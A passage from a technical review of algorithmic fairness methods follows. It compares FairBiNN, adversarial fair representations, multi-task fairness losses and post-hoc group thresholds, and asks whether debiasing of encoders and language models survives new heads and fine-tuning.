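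The most informative experiment compares FairBiNN with the weighted objective in the same network, with the same number of weights and optimisation settings. On Adult, the prediction loss after 200 passes through the data was about 0.23 with FairBiNN and 0.26 with the weighted objective. That difference is weak evidence on its own, because FairBiNN's accuracy layers are not trained for fairness. The trade-off curves are better evidence, and they show that FairBiNN was more accurate at each level of fairness on both Adult and Health. Its lead on Adult was largest where the parity gap was smallest. Training took about as long with either method, roughly 0.6 seconds per pass on Adult and one second on Health.

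This comparison rules out extra data or a larger network as the cause, which many of the studies in earlier sections could not. Tuning could still explain the difference. The weighted objective gave erratic results on Health and deteriorated quickly as the emphasis on fairness grew, which suggests that training did not minimise it well. Using the same settings for both methods is a fair test only if the settings suit both. A better test would tune the learning rate for each method separately and check how close the weighted objective came to its minimum.

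FairBiNN also did better than seven published methods on Adult and about as well as the best of them on Health. Several of these methods, including FCRL and MaxEnt-ARL, are designed for the broader goal of producing a fair representation, while FairBiNN has the easier task of making only its own predictions fair.

### Where the fairness layers go

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues tried four positions for the fairness layer on Adult and five on Health, keeping the total number of weights constant. The last hidden layer gave the highest accuracy and the smallest fairness gap on both datasets. They suggest this is because the features are richest there and the layer influences predictions most directly. They did not test these explanations separately, but the second fits the objective well, since equalising the rate of positive predictions only requires control over the output.

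This result supports training layers near the output, as last-layer retraining does. Mao and colleagues got their smallest gap by training a block near the input, but they trained only one block at a time and used a balanced set of photographs, so the two experiments don't directly conflict.

The best number of fairness layers depended on the data. Each version's score is an area computed from its trade-off curve, where larger is better. On Adult, the score fell from 0.411 with one layer to 0.349 with three, while on Health it rose from 0.492 to 0.531.

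The CelebA experiment used a ResNet-18 trained to predict whether a person is attractive, is smiling or has wavy hair, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and compared three types of fairness layer. A convolutional layer applies small filters across an image, and a residual block adds a skip connection around such layers. The table gives average precision, which is high when a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, followed by the demographic parity gap and the equal-opportunity gap (the difference in true-positive rates).

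| Fairness layer | Average precision | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 0.646 | 0.072 | 0.084 |
| Convolutional layer | 0.617 | 0.058 | 0.099 |
| Residual block | 0.568 | 0.040 | 0.126 |

The residual block had the narrowest parity gap but the widest equal-opportunity gap. The researchers call it the fairest of the three types and credit its position in the encoder and its skip connection. From each row of the table to the next, the parity gap narrows, precision falls and the equal-opportunity gap widens. The three types may have reached different points on a similar trade-off curve, but testing one setting per type can't show whether they did.

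They also plotted the representation in two dimensions. Men and women formed separate clusters without the fairness layer but not with it. This is weak evidence that the layer removed information about sex, because a classifier can find differences that don't show up in a two-dimensional plot. A leakage test like the one Hauzenberger and colleagues used would be more direct.

### Parity without equal opportunity

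The two fairness measures conflicted most on a graph of about 400 NBA basketball players, linked by their Twitter connections. The task was to predict whether a player earns more than the median salary, and the sensitive attribute was whether the player is American. The table compares FairBiNN with FairGAT, an earlier fairness method for the same kind of graph network, on this graph and two from Pokec. Each cell gives accuracy, AUC, the parity gap and the equal-opportunity gap, all in percentage points.

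| Dataset | FairGAT | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 70.1 / 76.5 / 0.5 / 0.8 | 71.0 / 77.6 / 0.9 / 1.0 |
| Pokec-n | 70.0 / 74.9 / 0.6 / 0.8 | 70.1 / 75.8 / 0.6 / 3.0 |
| NBA | 71.5 / 77.5 / 0.7 / 0.7 | 77.1 / 78.0 / 0.3 / 12.8 |

On the NBA data, FairBiNN almost equalised the rates of positive predictions, but its equal-opportunity gap was 12.78 points, meaning that it correctly classified players who earned more than the median far more often in one nationality group than in the other. The size of the gap is uncertain because there are so few players, though its spread across five runs was only 2.9 points. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues' description of the result as effective mitigation of discrimination holds only for demographic parity, the measure they trained on.

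Accuracy on this dataset was 5.6 points higher, but AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off, was only half a point higher. Much of the accuracy lead may therefore come from a better cut-off rather than a better ranking of the players.

### A later comparison by other researchers

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, compared their method, GFB, with several other methods, including FairBiNN, EPO and FairBayes. EPO trains a network on accuracy and fairness together, aiming for a chosen balance between them. FairBayes trains classifiers in the ordinary way, with no fairness training, and then picks a separate cut-off for each group.

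Each cell gives two scores for a method's trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity, both averaged over five runs. The first is the area that the method's best results cover, where higher is better. The second measures how poor its worst results are, where lower is better.

| Dataset | FairBiNN | EPO | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.692 / 0.383 | 0.773 / 0.456 | 0.726 / 0.262 | 0.820 / 0.227 |
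| UTKFace | 0.888 / 0.258 | 0.846 / 0.444 | 0.820 / 0.156 | 0.858 / 0.101 |
| Adult | 0.755 / 0.351 | 0.724 / 0.480 | 0.785 / 0.253 | 0.801 / 0.251 |
| COMPAS | 0.841 / 0.216 | 0.819 / 0.221 | 0.760 / 0.172 | 0.816 / 0.140 |

FairBiNN had the best first score on UTKFace and COMPAS, and it beat EPO on seven of the eight measures. These results somewhat support the claim that separating the two objectives can help. However, EPO also differs from FairBiNN in other ways, and the margin on COMPAS is well within the variation between runs.

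FairBiNN compares less favourably with FairBayes, which chooses cut-offs after training. FairBayes had better first scores on CelebA and Adult, though the difference on Adult was smaller than the variation between runs. It also had better second scores on all four datasets, so FairBiNN produced poorer models at some settings. FairBiNN also needs a newly trained network for each trade-off, while FairBayes only needs new cut-offs. However, FairBayes needs each person's group membership at prediction time.

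MOSEL, the method from Celik and colleagues, also lets a user change the trade-off between objectives without retraining. It feeds the desired balance into the later layers as an extra input, and during training it draws a new balance at random for each batch. The proof that its solutions are Pareto stationary, meaning that no small change improves every loss to first order, relies on both parts of the network minimising the same weighted loss. The proof also covers an ordinary network trained on a weighted objective, so it gives no theoretical reason to assign different losses to different layers.

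### Dividing the fairness loss between tasks

Training different layers with different losses predates FairBiNN. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, studied networks that make several predictions from one shared representation, with a separate head for each. They first showed that sharing a representation can affect fairness even without a fairness objective. On Adult, training one network to predict both whether a person had a high income and whether they had capital gains reduced the error on capital gains by 1.1% compared with a separate network, but widened the gap in false-positive rates between men and women by 11.6%.

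Their method, MTA-F, divides each task's fairness loss between its head and the shared layers. Only people with a negative label can become false positives. Let $N_t$ be the people with a negative label on task $t$, and $E_t$ those among them who are negative on no other task. With $F(S)$ for the fairness loss computed on a set of people $S$, the two parts are

$$F_t^{\text{head}}=F(E_t),\qquad F_t^{\text{shared}}=F(N_t)-F(E_t)$$

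For the income task, $E_t$ contains low-income people who have capital gains. The income head trains on the gap among these people, and the shared layers train on the remainder. Unlike FairBiNN, MTA-F uses the prediction loss to train every layer. The formula has a weakness because the shared layers minimise a difference, which they can lower by widening the gap among the people in $E_t$. The head then has to correct this.

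Wang and colleagues compared MTA-F with a method that applies each task's whole fairness loss to both its head and the shared layers. The table gives the average gap in false-positive rates, then the average error, each divided by its value for a separate network without a fairness objective. The second dataset covers law students, and its tasks are to predict who passes the bar exam and who gets high first-year grades.

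| Fairness loss | Adult | Law students |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 / 1.104 | 0.350 / 0.978 |
| Same loss for all layers | 0.087 / 1.103 | 0.113 / 0.986 |
| Divided (MTA-F) | 0.044 / 1.082 | 0.031 / 0.973 |

Dividing the loss improved both fairness and accuracy with the same network and data. However, the researchers trained 20,000 versions with each method and selected the results from the best trade-offs on the test set. In their earlier experiment on Adult, a shared network without a fairness objective had a relative gap of about 1.06. Varying the task weights and selecting on test data reduced it to 0.344 (top row), still without a fairness objective. All three methods benefited from this selection, but it makes the difference between 0.087 and 0.044 hard to trust. They also tested a set of loan applicants, with only 200 people in the test set.

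Later work addresses the same concern about shared layers in other ways. *FairBranch* (2023) reports that the fairness losses of different tasks can pull shared layers in opposite directions, so that making one task fairer makes another less fair. It groups compatible tasks into branches and corrects the conflicting gradients. *Learning to Teach Fairness-aware Deep Multi-task Learning* (2022) separates the objectives by time instead of by layer. Its method learns whether to use the accuracy loss or the fairness loss at each training step.

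When a fairness objective reaches only some layers, the others can work against it. *FairMT* (2025) raises this problem for methods that constrain only the shared encoder, because the heads can still pick up the remaining bias. FairBiNN's accuracy layers can also work against the fairness objective, and in the two-weight example $a$ does so at every step. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) avoids this by adding a layer after the output that solves a small optimisation problem to make the predictions satisfy a chosen parity condition. The earlier layers can then train freely without undoing the condition. Enforcing it on every small batch would be too restrictive, so for predictions that arrive a few at a time the paper uses a separate algorithm that guarantees fairness over the whole stream.

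## The case for training the whole representation

A layer that makes one model's predictions fair does nothing for the next model built on the same encoder. Researchers who want to train the encoder itself for fairness see this as the main weakness of methods that correct only the output. A hospital or bank may use one encoder for dozens of tasks, many of them unplanned when it was trained. These researchers argue that if the representation contains no information about the sensitive attribute, models built on it will be fair even if their developers have no group labels and don't try to make them fair.

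The idea goes back to a 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues, who hoped that a fair representation could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier" (quoted in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021). Under some conditions it can, but the evidence that this protection carries over to new data and remains after further training is much weaker.

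### Why independence protects every head

Suppose the representation $Z$ is statistically independent of sex, so that it has the same distribution among men as among women. Take any head $g$, and let $S$ be the set of representations to which it answers "yes". Then

$$\begin{aligned}P(g(Z)=1\mid A=m)&=P(Z\in S\mid A=m)\\&=P(Z\in S\mid A=w)=P(g(Z)=1\mid A=w)\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows from the first by independence, and the other steps use the definition of $S$. The demographic parity gap is therefore zero for every head, or $\Delta^*=0$ in the notation of the first section.

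The converse is also true. Every set $S$ defines a possible head, so if all heads satisfy parity, the two distributions must agree on every set, which is what independence means. Independence is therefore the weakest condition that guarantees parity for every head.

The proof assumes that the head receives only $Z$. If a bank also gives the head an applicant's sex or postcode, the gap can return.

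A similar argument works for equalised odds. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) match the two groups' representations separately for each label. If blond men and blond women have the same distribution of representations, and so do men and women who are not blond, then every head satisfies equalised odds for hair colour.

They also show that this limits the parity gap. Let $t$ be the share of blond people to whom a head answers "yes" and $f$ the share of other people. Both shares are the same for men and women, so if $p_m$ and $p_w$ are the proportions who are blond, the parity gap is

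$$\left|p_m-p_w\right|\left|t-f\right|\le\left|p_m-p_w\right|$$

On the CelebA test set, the right-hand side is 0.179. The limit also applies to a head that predicts something else, such as smiling, but the guarantee of equalised odds applies only to hair colour.

### How an adversary trains the encoder

Zemel and colleagues sorted people into a small number of types, called prototypes, and required each prototype $k$ to receive the same share of both groups:

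$$P(Z=k\mid A=m)=P(Z=k\mid A=w)$$

With few prototypes, a computer can compare these shares directly. But Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* that a short list of prototypes carries much less information than a vector of numbers. Direct comparison is impractical for a vector of 2,048 numbers, so later methods train an adversary to detect differences between the groups.

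The method of Madras and colleagues has four parts: an encoder $\phi$, a head $g$, an adversary $c$ that predicts the sensitive attribute from the representation, and a decoder $r$ that tries to rebuild the input. They are trained on

$$\min_{\phi,g,r}\;\max_{c}\;\;\alpha L_{\text{task}}(g(z),y)+\beta L_{\text{rebuild}}(r(z,a),x)+\gamma L_{\text{adv}}(c(z),a)$$

where $z=\phi(x)$ and the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each term. For demographic parity, the adversary's score is

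$$L_{\text{adv}}=1-e_m-e_w$$

where $e_m$ and $e_w$ are its average errors on men and on women. The score is 1 if the adversary is always right and 0 if it gives everyone the same answer. Counting both groups equally matters when one is much larger, because an adversary could otherwise do well simply by always naming the larger group.

Training alternates between two steps. In one, the adversary stays fixed while the encoder, head and decoder change. The signal reaches the encoder's weights $\theta_\phi$ by the chain rule:

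$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta_\phi}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta_\phi}$$

The first factor measures how the adversary's score changes with each number in the representation. If a high value of one number leads the adversary to predict "man", the update pushes that number down for men and up for women. The second factor converts this into changes to the encoder's weights. In the other step, the encoder stays fixed and the adversary trains on the new representations to detect any remaining differences.

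Last-layer retraining cannot use this signal, because the encoder is frozen. One could still train an adversary on the head's predictions, but that would protect only one task.

The decoder matters if the representation is meant for other tasks. Madras and colleagues explain that without it, the adversary removes any information that doesn't help predict the original label. The decoder receives the sensitive attribute separately, so the representation doesn't need to contain it.

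The method's weak point is the adversary. Song and colleagues define the goal as limiting the mutual information between the representation and the sensitive attribute. If this information is zero, no model can use the representation to predict the attribute better than chance. Their adversarial estimate of the mutual information is an upper bound only if the adversary is the best possible. They also give a bound that always holds, because a representation cannot contain more information about the attribute than it contains in total. But enforcing that bound also removes useful information.

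In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) warn that a stronger model may still recover the attribute, so the finished representation needs a leakage test like the one Hauzenberger and colleagues used.

### New tasks on a frozen encoder

Madras and colleagues tested their encoder on ten tasks it had not been trained for, using the Heritage Health data with age over 70 as the sensitive attribute. Each task was to predict whether a patient had filed an insurance claim for a particular medical condition. They first trained the encoder to reconstruct patients' records while hiding age from an adversary that also saw each patient's risk of death. They then froze the encoder and trained a new head for each task, with no fairness objective.

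For comparison, they trained other networks to predict risk of death and reused their internal representations. One had no fairness objective, one had a fairness penalty on its predictions, and one had an adversary that saw only its predictions and the true labels. The table shows the equalised odds gap, which is the sum of the two differences in error rates, averaged over the ten new tasks. The last column shows how accurately a new network could predict a patient's age group from each representation. Always guessing the larger group would be about 74% accurate.

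| How the encoder was trained | Average gap on new tasks | Accuracy on age group |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness objective | 0.244 | 78.7% |
| Fairness penalty on predictions | 0.232 | 78.4% |
| Adversary on predictions | 0.249 | about 78.7% |
| Adversary on the representation | 0.158 | 76.1% |

This is good evidence that fairness on one task doesn't automatically carry over to others. Even though every weight was trained, the networks with a fairness objective on their predictions were about as unfair on new tasks as the network with no fairness objective. The objective had to apply to the representation, because training the encoder's weights was not enough.

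The adversarial encoder gave the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks, and lost only slightly more accuracy than the other encoders. But its average gap of 0.158 is far from zero, and age was still partly recoverable from the representation. Since about 26% of patients were over 70, predicting that age group with 76.1% accuracy means that $\Delta^*$ is at least roughly 0.08, compared with 0.17 for the encoder with a penalty on its predictions. Some leakage is expected, because the researchers trained for equalised odds, which lets the representation differ between age groups to the extent that their risk of death differs.

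### Bias that returns with a new head

Language models show the same problem more directly. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to predict people's occupations from their biographies, changing the training data in several ways to reduce gender bias. They then froze each model's encoder and trained a new classification layer on it.

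For each occupation, they subtracted the rate of correct predictions for men from the rate for women. Their main measure of bias is the correlation between this difference and the share of women in the occupation. A high correlation means the model tends to be more accurate for women, relative to men, in occupations with more women. They also scored how easily a separate model could learn to predict gender from the representation, with higher scores meaning it was easier.

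| Training data | Ease of predicting gender | Correlation, original head | Correlation, new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples until each occupation had equally many men and women cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but training a new head brought it back to 0.70. The encoder still held nearly as much information about gender as before, but the original head had used it differently. The difference between men and women in how often a predicted occupation was correct did stay low with the new head.

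The last row of the table complicates the case for fair representations. Removing names and gendered words made gender much harder to predict than any other method did, but the correlation stayed at about 0.70. Reducing the information about gender without eliminating it may do little to make predictions fairer.

Results were better on the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training sentences reduced the difference in F1 score between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 to 2.3 points. With a new head, the difference rose only to 3.7 points, so most of the improvement was in the encoder.

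### When balanced data come too late

Leakage is a problem if later users are careless or hostile. Dullerud, Roth and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?* that an encoder trained on unbalanced data can also harm users who balance their own data. They studied deep metric learning, which trains an encoder to place similar images close together and is common in face recognition.

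Most of their evidence comes from photographs of birds. The researchers picked 50 species at random, removed 90% of those species' training images, and added images of the other species to keep the total the same. They trained a ResNet-50 encoder on this unbalanced set, froze it, and fitted a logistic regression on the original balanced images. They also trained a control encoder on balanced images, and repeated the experiment with ten different sets of species.

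The table shows how much lower accuracy was for the 50 chosen species, in percentage points, after training the head on balanced data. The rows are four ways of training the encoder. Margin and triplet loss both train it to place images of the same species closer together than images of different species, and the second part of each name is the method for selecting which images to compare.

| Encoder training | Balanced encoder | Unbalanced encoder |
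|---|---|---|
| Margin loss, distance-weighted | 1.4 | 13.1 |
| Margin loss, semi-hard | 1.6 | 13.1 |
| Triplet loss, distance-weighted | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| Triplet loss, semi-hard | 2.0 | 13.4 |

In all four cases, a balanced head left a gap of at least 13 points. In a similar experiment with photographs of cars, a gap remained even when the encoder's training data were only mildly unbalanced, with a 40 to 60 split.

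These results are consistent with the success of last-layer retraining on CelebA. CelebA contains few blond men, but an encoder can learn what blond hair looks like from its 22,880 blond women. In the bird experiment, the disadvantaged groups are the species themselves, so the encoder was trained on few examples of what it needed to recognise, and retraining the last layer cannot make up for that.

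The control encoder also saw ten times as many images of the chosen species, so its advantage came from more relevant data as well as from balance. Dullerud and colleagues conclude that the bias cannot be fixed in the head, but their experiments do not fully support this, because they tried balanced data with several kinds of classifier but no fairness penalty. Gupta and colleagues (2026) later kept one chest X-ray encoder frozen and found that racial gaps narrowed or widened depending on the module placed on top, so the gaps do not depend on the encoder alone.

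Dullerud and colleagues also proposed a remedy, PARADE, which trains two final layers on one shared network, one to learn similarity between classes and the other to learn similarity in the sensitive attribute. A small extra network looks for correlations between the two, and reversing its gradient trains the shared network to reduce them. PARADE then discards the layer for the sensitive attribute.

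PARADE's results for people were disappointing. On CelebA, with skin tone as the sensitive attribute, it narrowed the gap in how often a face's nearest neighbour in the representation was a correct match, from 12.2 to 8.5 points. But the accuracy gap of a classifier trained on that representation grew from 8.2 to 13.1 points. The researchers attribute this to the darkest skin tone, which makes up less than 1% of the data. PARADE discouraged the network from using skin tone, and there were too few of these faces for it to learn other similarities between them. On a second face dataset, the accuracy gap was about one point with or without PARADE.

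A better case for changing the encoder comes from the medical study by Müller and Berens (2026). Separating disease from the patient's sex in the representation reduced reliance on the shortcut more than balancing the data did.

### Why no encoder can guarantee fairness everywhere

The independence argument holds for one population, but people who later use the encoder may apply it to a different one. Lechner and colleagues prove that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population, unless it allows only heads that give everyone the same prediction.

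This is because a head that answers "yes" to some people and "no" to others must give some man and some woman different answers. If every man got the same answer as every woman, everyone would get the same answer. In a population made up only of people like that man and that woman, the parity gap is 1.

Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an encoder designed on data with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. Changing the groups' sizes alone does not violate independence, because independence compares the distributions within each group. It fails when the kind of people within a group changes, for instance if one branch attracts wealthier men than the designer's data contained.

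They also consider equalised odds on two tasks. A representation that allows accurate predictions on both tasks cannot guarantee equalised odds on both for every head, except in trivial cases. Suppose a representation supports perfect predictions of both blond hair and smiling. Someone could use the hair-colour head to predict smiling, and it would label about 20% of women and 2% of men as smiling. Since smiling doesn't explain that difference, the head would violate equalised odds for smiling.

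An honest user would not choose that head, because a perfect predictor of smiling is available and satisfies equalised odds. This result therefore matters most for protecting against people who want to discriminate. Lechner and colleagues call the search for universally fair representations "basically a futile effort". They are right that universal fairness cannot be guaranteed, but Madras and colleagues show that an encoder can still reduce unfairness on new tasks when the population stays the same.

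### Whether fairness survives fine-tuning

So far the encoder has stayed frozen after its fairness training, but developers often fine-tune all of it for their own task. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Jin, Barbieri and colleagues tested whether the effects of fairness training survive this fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa with a fairness objective on one dataset, replaced its head, and fine-tuned the whole model on another dataset without that objective.

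One of their tasks was detecting hate speech, where models often flag harmless sentences that mention groups such as Muslims. The fairness objective penalised the model according to how much its prediction changed when a group's name was removed. The table shows the gap between the false-alarm rate for each group's name and the overall rate, summed over the names, on 77,000 sentences made from templates. Lower is better. The first column of results uses two halves of a dataset of posts from the social network Gab. The others transfer between Gab and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

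| Training before the final task | Gab to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Gab to Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Without a fairness objective | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| With a fairness objective | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| None, but fairness objective in the final task | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The effect of fairness training clearly lasted into the second stage when both stages used the same kind of data. When the data changed, most of the improvement came simply from training on a related task. The fairness objective added only one or two points, about as much as results varied between runs. Addressing fairness in the final task worked much better in all three cases.

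On a different task, detecting toxic tweets, fairness training worked better early than in the final task. Accuracy on harmless tweets in African American English was 81.2% after earlier adversarial training, 78.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, and 77.5% with adversarial training in the final task. Fairness training on predicting occupations did not carry over to working out what pronouns refer to, and the resulting model was more biased than one fine-tuned directly. Training one encoder against several kinds of bias gave mixed results that depended on which datasets were combined.

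Jin and colleagues suggest that fairness lasted in some cases because group names had little influence on the predictions of models trained for fairness, and small changes to the weights did little to increase that influence. Later fine-tuning was therefore less likely to restore it.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. Before fine-tuning RoBERTa on biographies and on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, they removed gender directions from its word embeddings, added random noise, or replaced all its weights with random ones.

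These changes had little effect on the fairness of the fine-tuned models. The model recognised surgeons described as "he" about 1.3 times as often as surgeons described as "she", however much gender information the researchers removed beforehand. Even a model that started from random weights developed much the same gender disparities across occupations, so the fine-tuning data were enough to produce them.

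A regression supported this reading. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. A reduction in the original model's bias as large as the one the debiasing method achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

Balancing the fine-tuning data doesn't always solve the problem. Steed and colleagues equalised the number of biographies using "he" and "she" in each occupation and found that the disparities hardly changed. Orgad and colleagues had much more success with a similar method on the same biographies. One possible reason is that Steed and colleagues had already removed the pronouns from the text. The two studies also used different measures. Steed and colleagues' main statistic, a correlation of 0.94 between the disparities before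 and after balancing, shows that the pattern of disparities stayed the same, but not whether their size changed.

Pretraining mattered more for the toxic comments. The pretrained model flagged the word "gay" by itself as toxic. Removing every mention of such words from the fine-tuning data corrected the bias in a model with random starting weights, but not in the pretrained model. A pretrained encoder can therefore introduce a bias that is not in the fine-tuning data.

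The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues trained the whole encoder for fairness on a related task, while Steed and colleagues used a debiasing method that changed only the word embeddings. Steed and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with Jin and colleagues', since in both studies later fine-tuning could overwrite bias from an earlier round.

Many current language models are adapted by prompting alone, which changes no weights and so cannot overwrite bias learned in pretraining. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* (2024) examined such models, including Mistral, and contrasted its results with the earlier finding that a pretrained model's bias has limited influence after fine-tuning. The case for a fair encoder is probably stronger when nobody will train the model again.

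### Freezing what has been made fair

Jin and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a new head to keep fine-tuning from undoing the encoder's fairness. This made fairness worse in two of three cases.

From Stormfront to Gab, freezing improved fairness, lowering the template score from 12.2 to 7.8, but F1 on the task fell from 49.9 to 45.4. From Gab to Stormfront, the template score rose from 6.9 to 8.2 and F1 fell from 56.4 to 47.3. The toxicity task is the closest to what fair representation learning is meant for, because the encoder had trained against an adversary and the new head had no fairness objective. On that task, freezing lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 83.3% and raised the rate of false alarms on tweets in African American English from 19% to 35%.

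Jin and colleagues suspect that a frozen encoder is not flexible enough for the new task, so the model relies on simple but misleading patterns. Penalizing changes to the weights instead of freezing them did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning either.

*PEFTDebias* (Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal, 2023) takes a middle course. It first trains a small module in BERT on text with swapped gender or race words, then freezes the module and fine-tunes the rest of the model for the task. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the module trains and the model stays frozen. The hope is that the module will keep its fairness while the other weights adapt.

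The table shows results when both stages used the same dataset. For biographies, each cell gives accuracy and the average gap in recognition rates between men and women, in percentage points. For hate speech on Gab, each cell gives F1 and the excess false alarms on posts that mention racial groups.

| What the first stage trained | Biographies | Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.3 / 13.05 | 68.8 / 1.01 |
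| All weights, none frozen later | 81.3 / 12.86 | 62.5 / 1.07 |
| Adapter | 81.3 / 13.22 | 67.4 / 0.78 |
| Artificial prompt words | 81.1 / 11.98 | 67.2 / 0.54 |
| LoRA | 81.3 / 13.67 | 66.9 / 0.73 |
| Sparse weight changes | 81.3 / 12.04 | 65.1 / 0.59 |

Debiasing all the weights and then fine-tuning them barely helped, as Steed and colleagues' results would suggest. Freezing a module helped more on Gab but slightly lowered F1. On the biographies, freezing the best of the four modules reduced the gap by only about one point, and freezing either of two of the others widened it slightly.

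The gains nearly disappeared when modules were moved to new datasets, even though this kind of reuse is their promised advantage. On a second collection of hate speech, the excess of false alarms was 0.34 without a module and between 0.31 and 0.34 with one. For gender, Agarwal and colleagues moved the modules to a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The test sentences give no reason to infer anything about gender, so the unbiased answer is "neutral". The model gave that answer 2% of the time without a module, 21% with the artificial prompt words, and no more than 2% with any other module. Only one of the four results was promising, and that model was still wrong in most cases.

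*FineDeb* (Saravanan, Mullick and colleagues, 2023) trains the encoder for fairness, freezes all of it, and then trains only the head for utility. Last-layer fairness training does the reverse, training the encoder for the task and the head for fairness.

The first stage uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Muslim" and "Christian". Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the representations of the sentences and $W_1$ and $W_2$ those of the differing words. Training minimises

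$$\left\lVert(S_1-S_2)-(W_1-W_2)\right\rVert^2$$

so that swapping the word changes the sentence's representation by no more than the difference between the words themselves. The second stage trains BERT's language-modelling head on news articles.

This objective is not designed to make representations independent of group. The two sentences may still have different representations, so a new model could predict which group a sentence mentions. The loss is also zero if the encoder gives every word and sentence the same representation, so the objective does not prevent the encoder from discarding useful information.

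The table compares FineDeb with the original BERT and with a version in which only the head received the extra training. Each cell gives the language score on StereoSet, then the stereotype scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The ideal stereotype score is 50.

| Model | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 84.2 / 60.3 / 57.3 | 84.2 / 57.0 / 62.3 | 84.2 / 59.7 / 62.9 |
| Head training only | 85.0 / 59.0 / 57.6 | 83.8 / 56.4 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 61.5 / 58.1 |
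| FineDeb | 77.7 / 53.3 / 54.6 | 75.4 / 50.8 / 65.2 | 74.1 / 50.4 / 44.8 |

FineDeb brought the StereoSet scores for race and religion almost to 50. Training the head alone did not, so the change came from the encoder. But the language score fell by 6 to 10 points, and a loss of language ability also moves StereoSet scores towards 50. On CrowS-Pairs, the score for race got worse. A third test, which measures associations in the representation itself, showed less bias for gender, no change for race and more bias for religion.

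Retraining the head did not restore the lost language ability, as one would expect if the encoder had discarded information the head needed. Saravanan and colleagues kept the encoder frozen in the second stage, so their results do not show whether freezing protected the encoder's fairness or only prevented the encoder from recovering.

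## How much a fair predictor loses when the representation is fixed

A frozen encoder may lack information that a new head needs, as FineDeb's apparently did. How much accuracy a fair predictor then loses depends on what the representation keeps, and in simple cases we can calculate the loss exactly.

A fair predictor loses no accuracy from a fixed representation if the frozen model's score equals the true probability of the outcome and the predictor may use group membership. In that case, setting a new threshold for each group gives the most accurate predictor that satisfies demographic parity, so retraining the encoder could not improve on it.

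### Why one threshold per group can be enough

A lender accepts or rejects applicants. Let $\eta$ be the probability that an applicant will repay, given everything the lender knows, including the applicant's sex. Accepting is right with probability $\eta$ and rejecting with probability $1-\eta$, so accepting instead of rejecting changes the chance of being right by $2\eta-1$. With no fairness constraint, the most accurate rule accepts everyone with $\eta$ above ½.

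Suppose this rule accepts men more often than women. Accepting one more man then widens the parity gap, by an amount proportional to $1/p_m$, where $p_m$ is the share of applicants who are men. Accepting one more woman narrows it in proportion to $1/p_w$. If $\lambda$ is the price put on the gap, the best rule accepts

$$\text{men with }\eta>\frac12+\frac{\lambda}{2p_m},\qquad\text{women with }\eta>\frac12-\frac{\lambda}{2p_w}$$

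*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses thresholds of this form and raises $\lambda$ until the gap is as small as required. If many applicants score exactly at the threshold, accepting all of them may overshoot parity and rejecting all of them may undershoot it, so the rule accepts a random fraction of them. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) includes this randomisation in a general form that covers several sensitive attributes at once.

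Hardt and colleagues had already proved more generally that, for any fairness criterion that depends only on outcomes, groups and predictions, an optimal predictor needs only the true probability and the group. Equalised odds can require more randomisation than parity because both the true-positive and false-positive rates have to match across groups, and one threshold per group may not achieve that. Choosing at random between two thresholds can give a group any mixture of their rates, which makes a match possible.

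They also calculated what each criterion would cost a lender that used FICO credit scores. Race was the sensitive attribute, and a bad loan was about 4.6 times as costly as a missed good one. The lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single threshold for everyone, 92.8% with equal true-positive rates, 80.2% with equalised odds and 69.8% with demographic parity. A more accurate score could reduce some of these losses.

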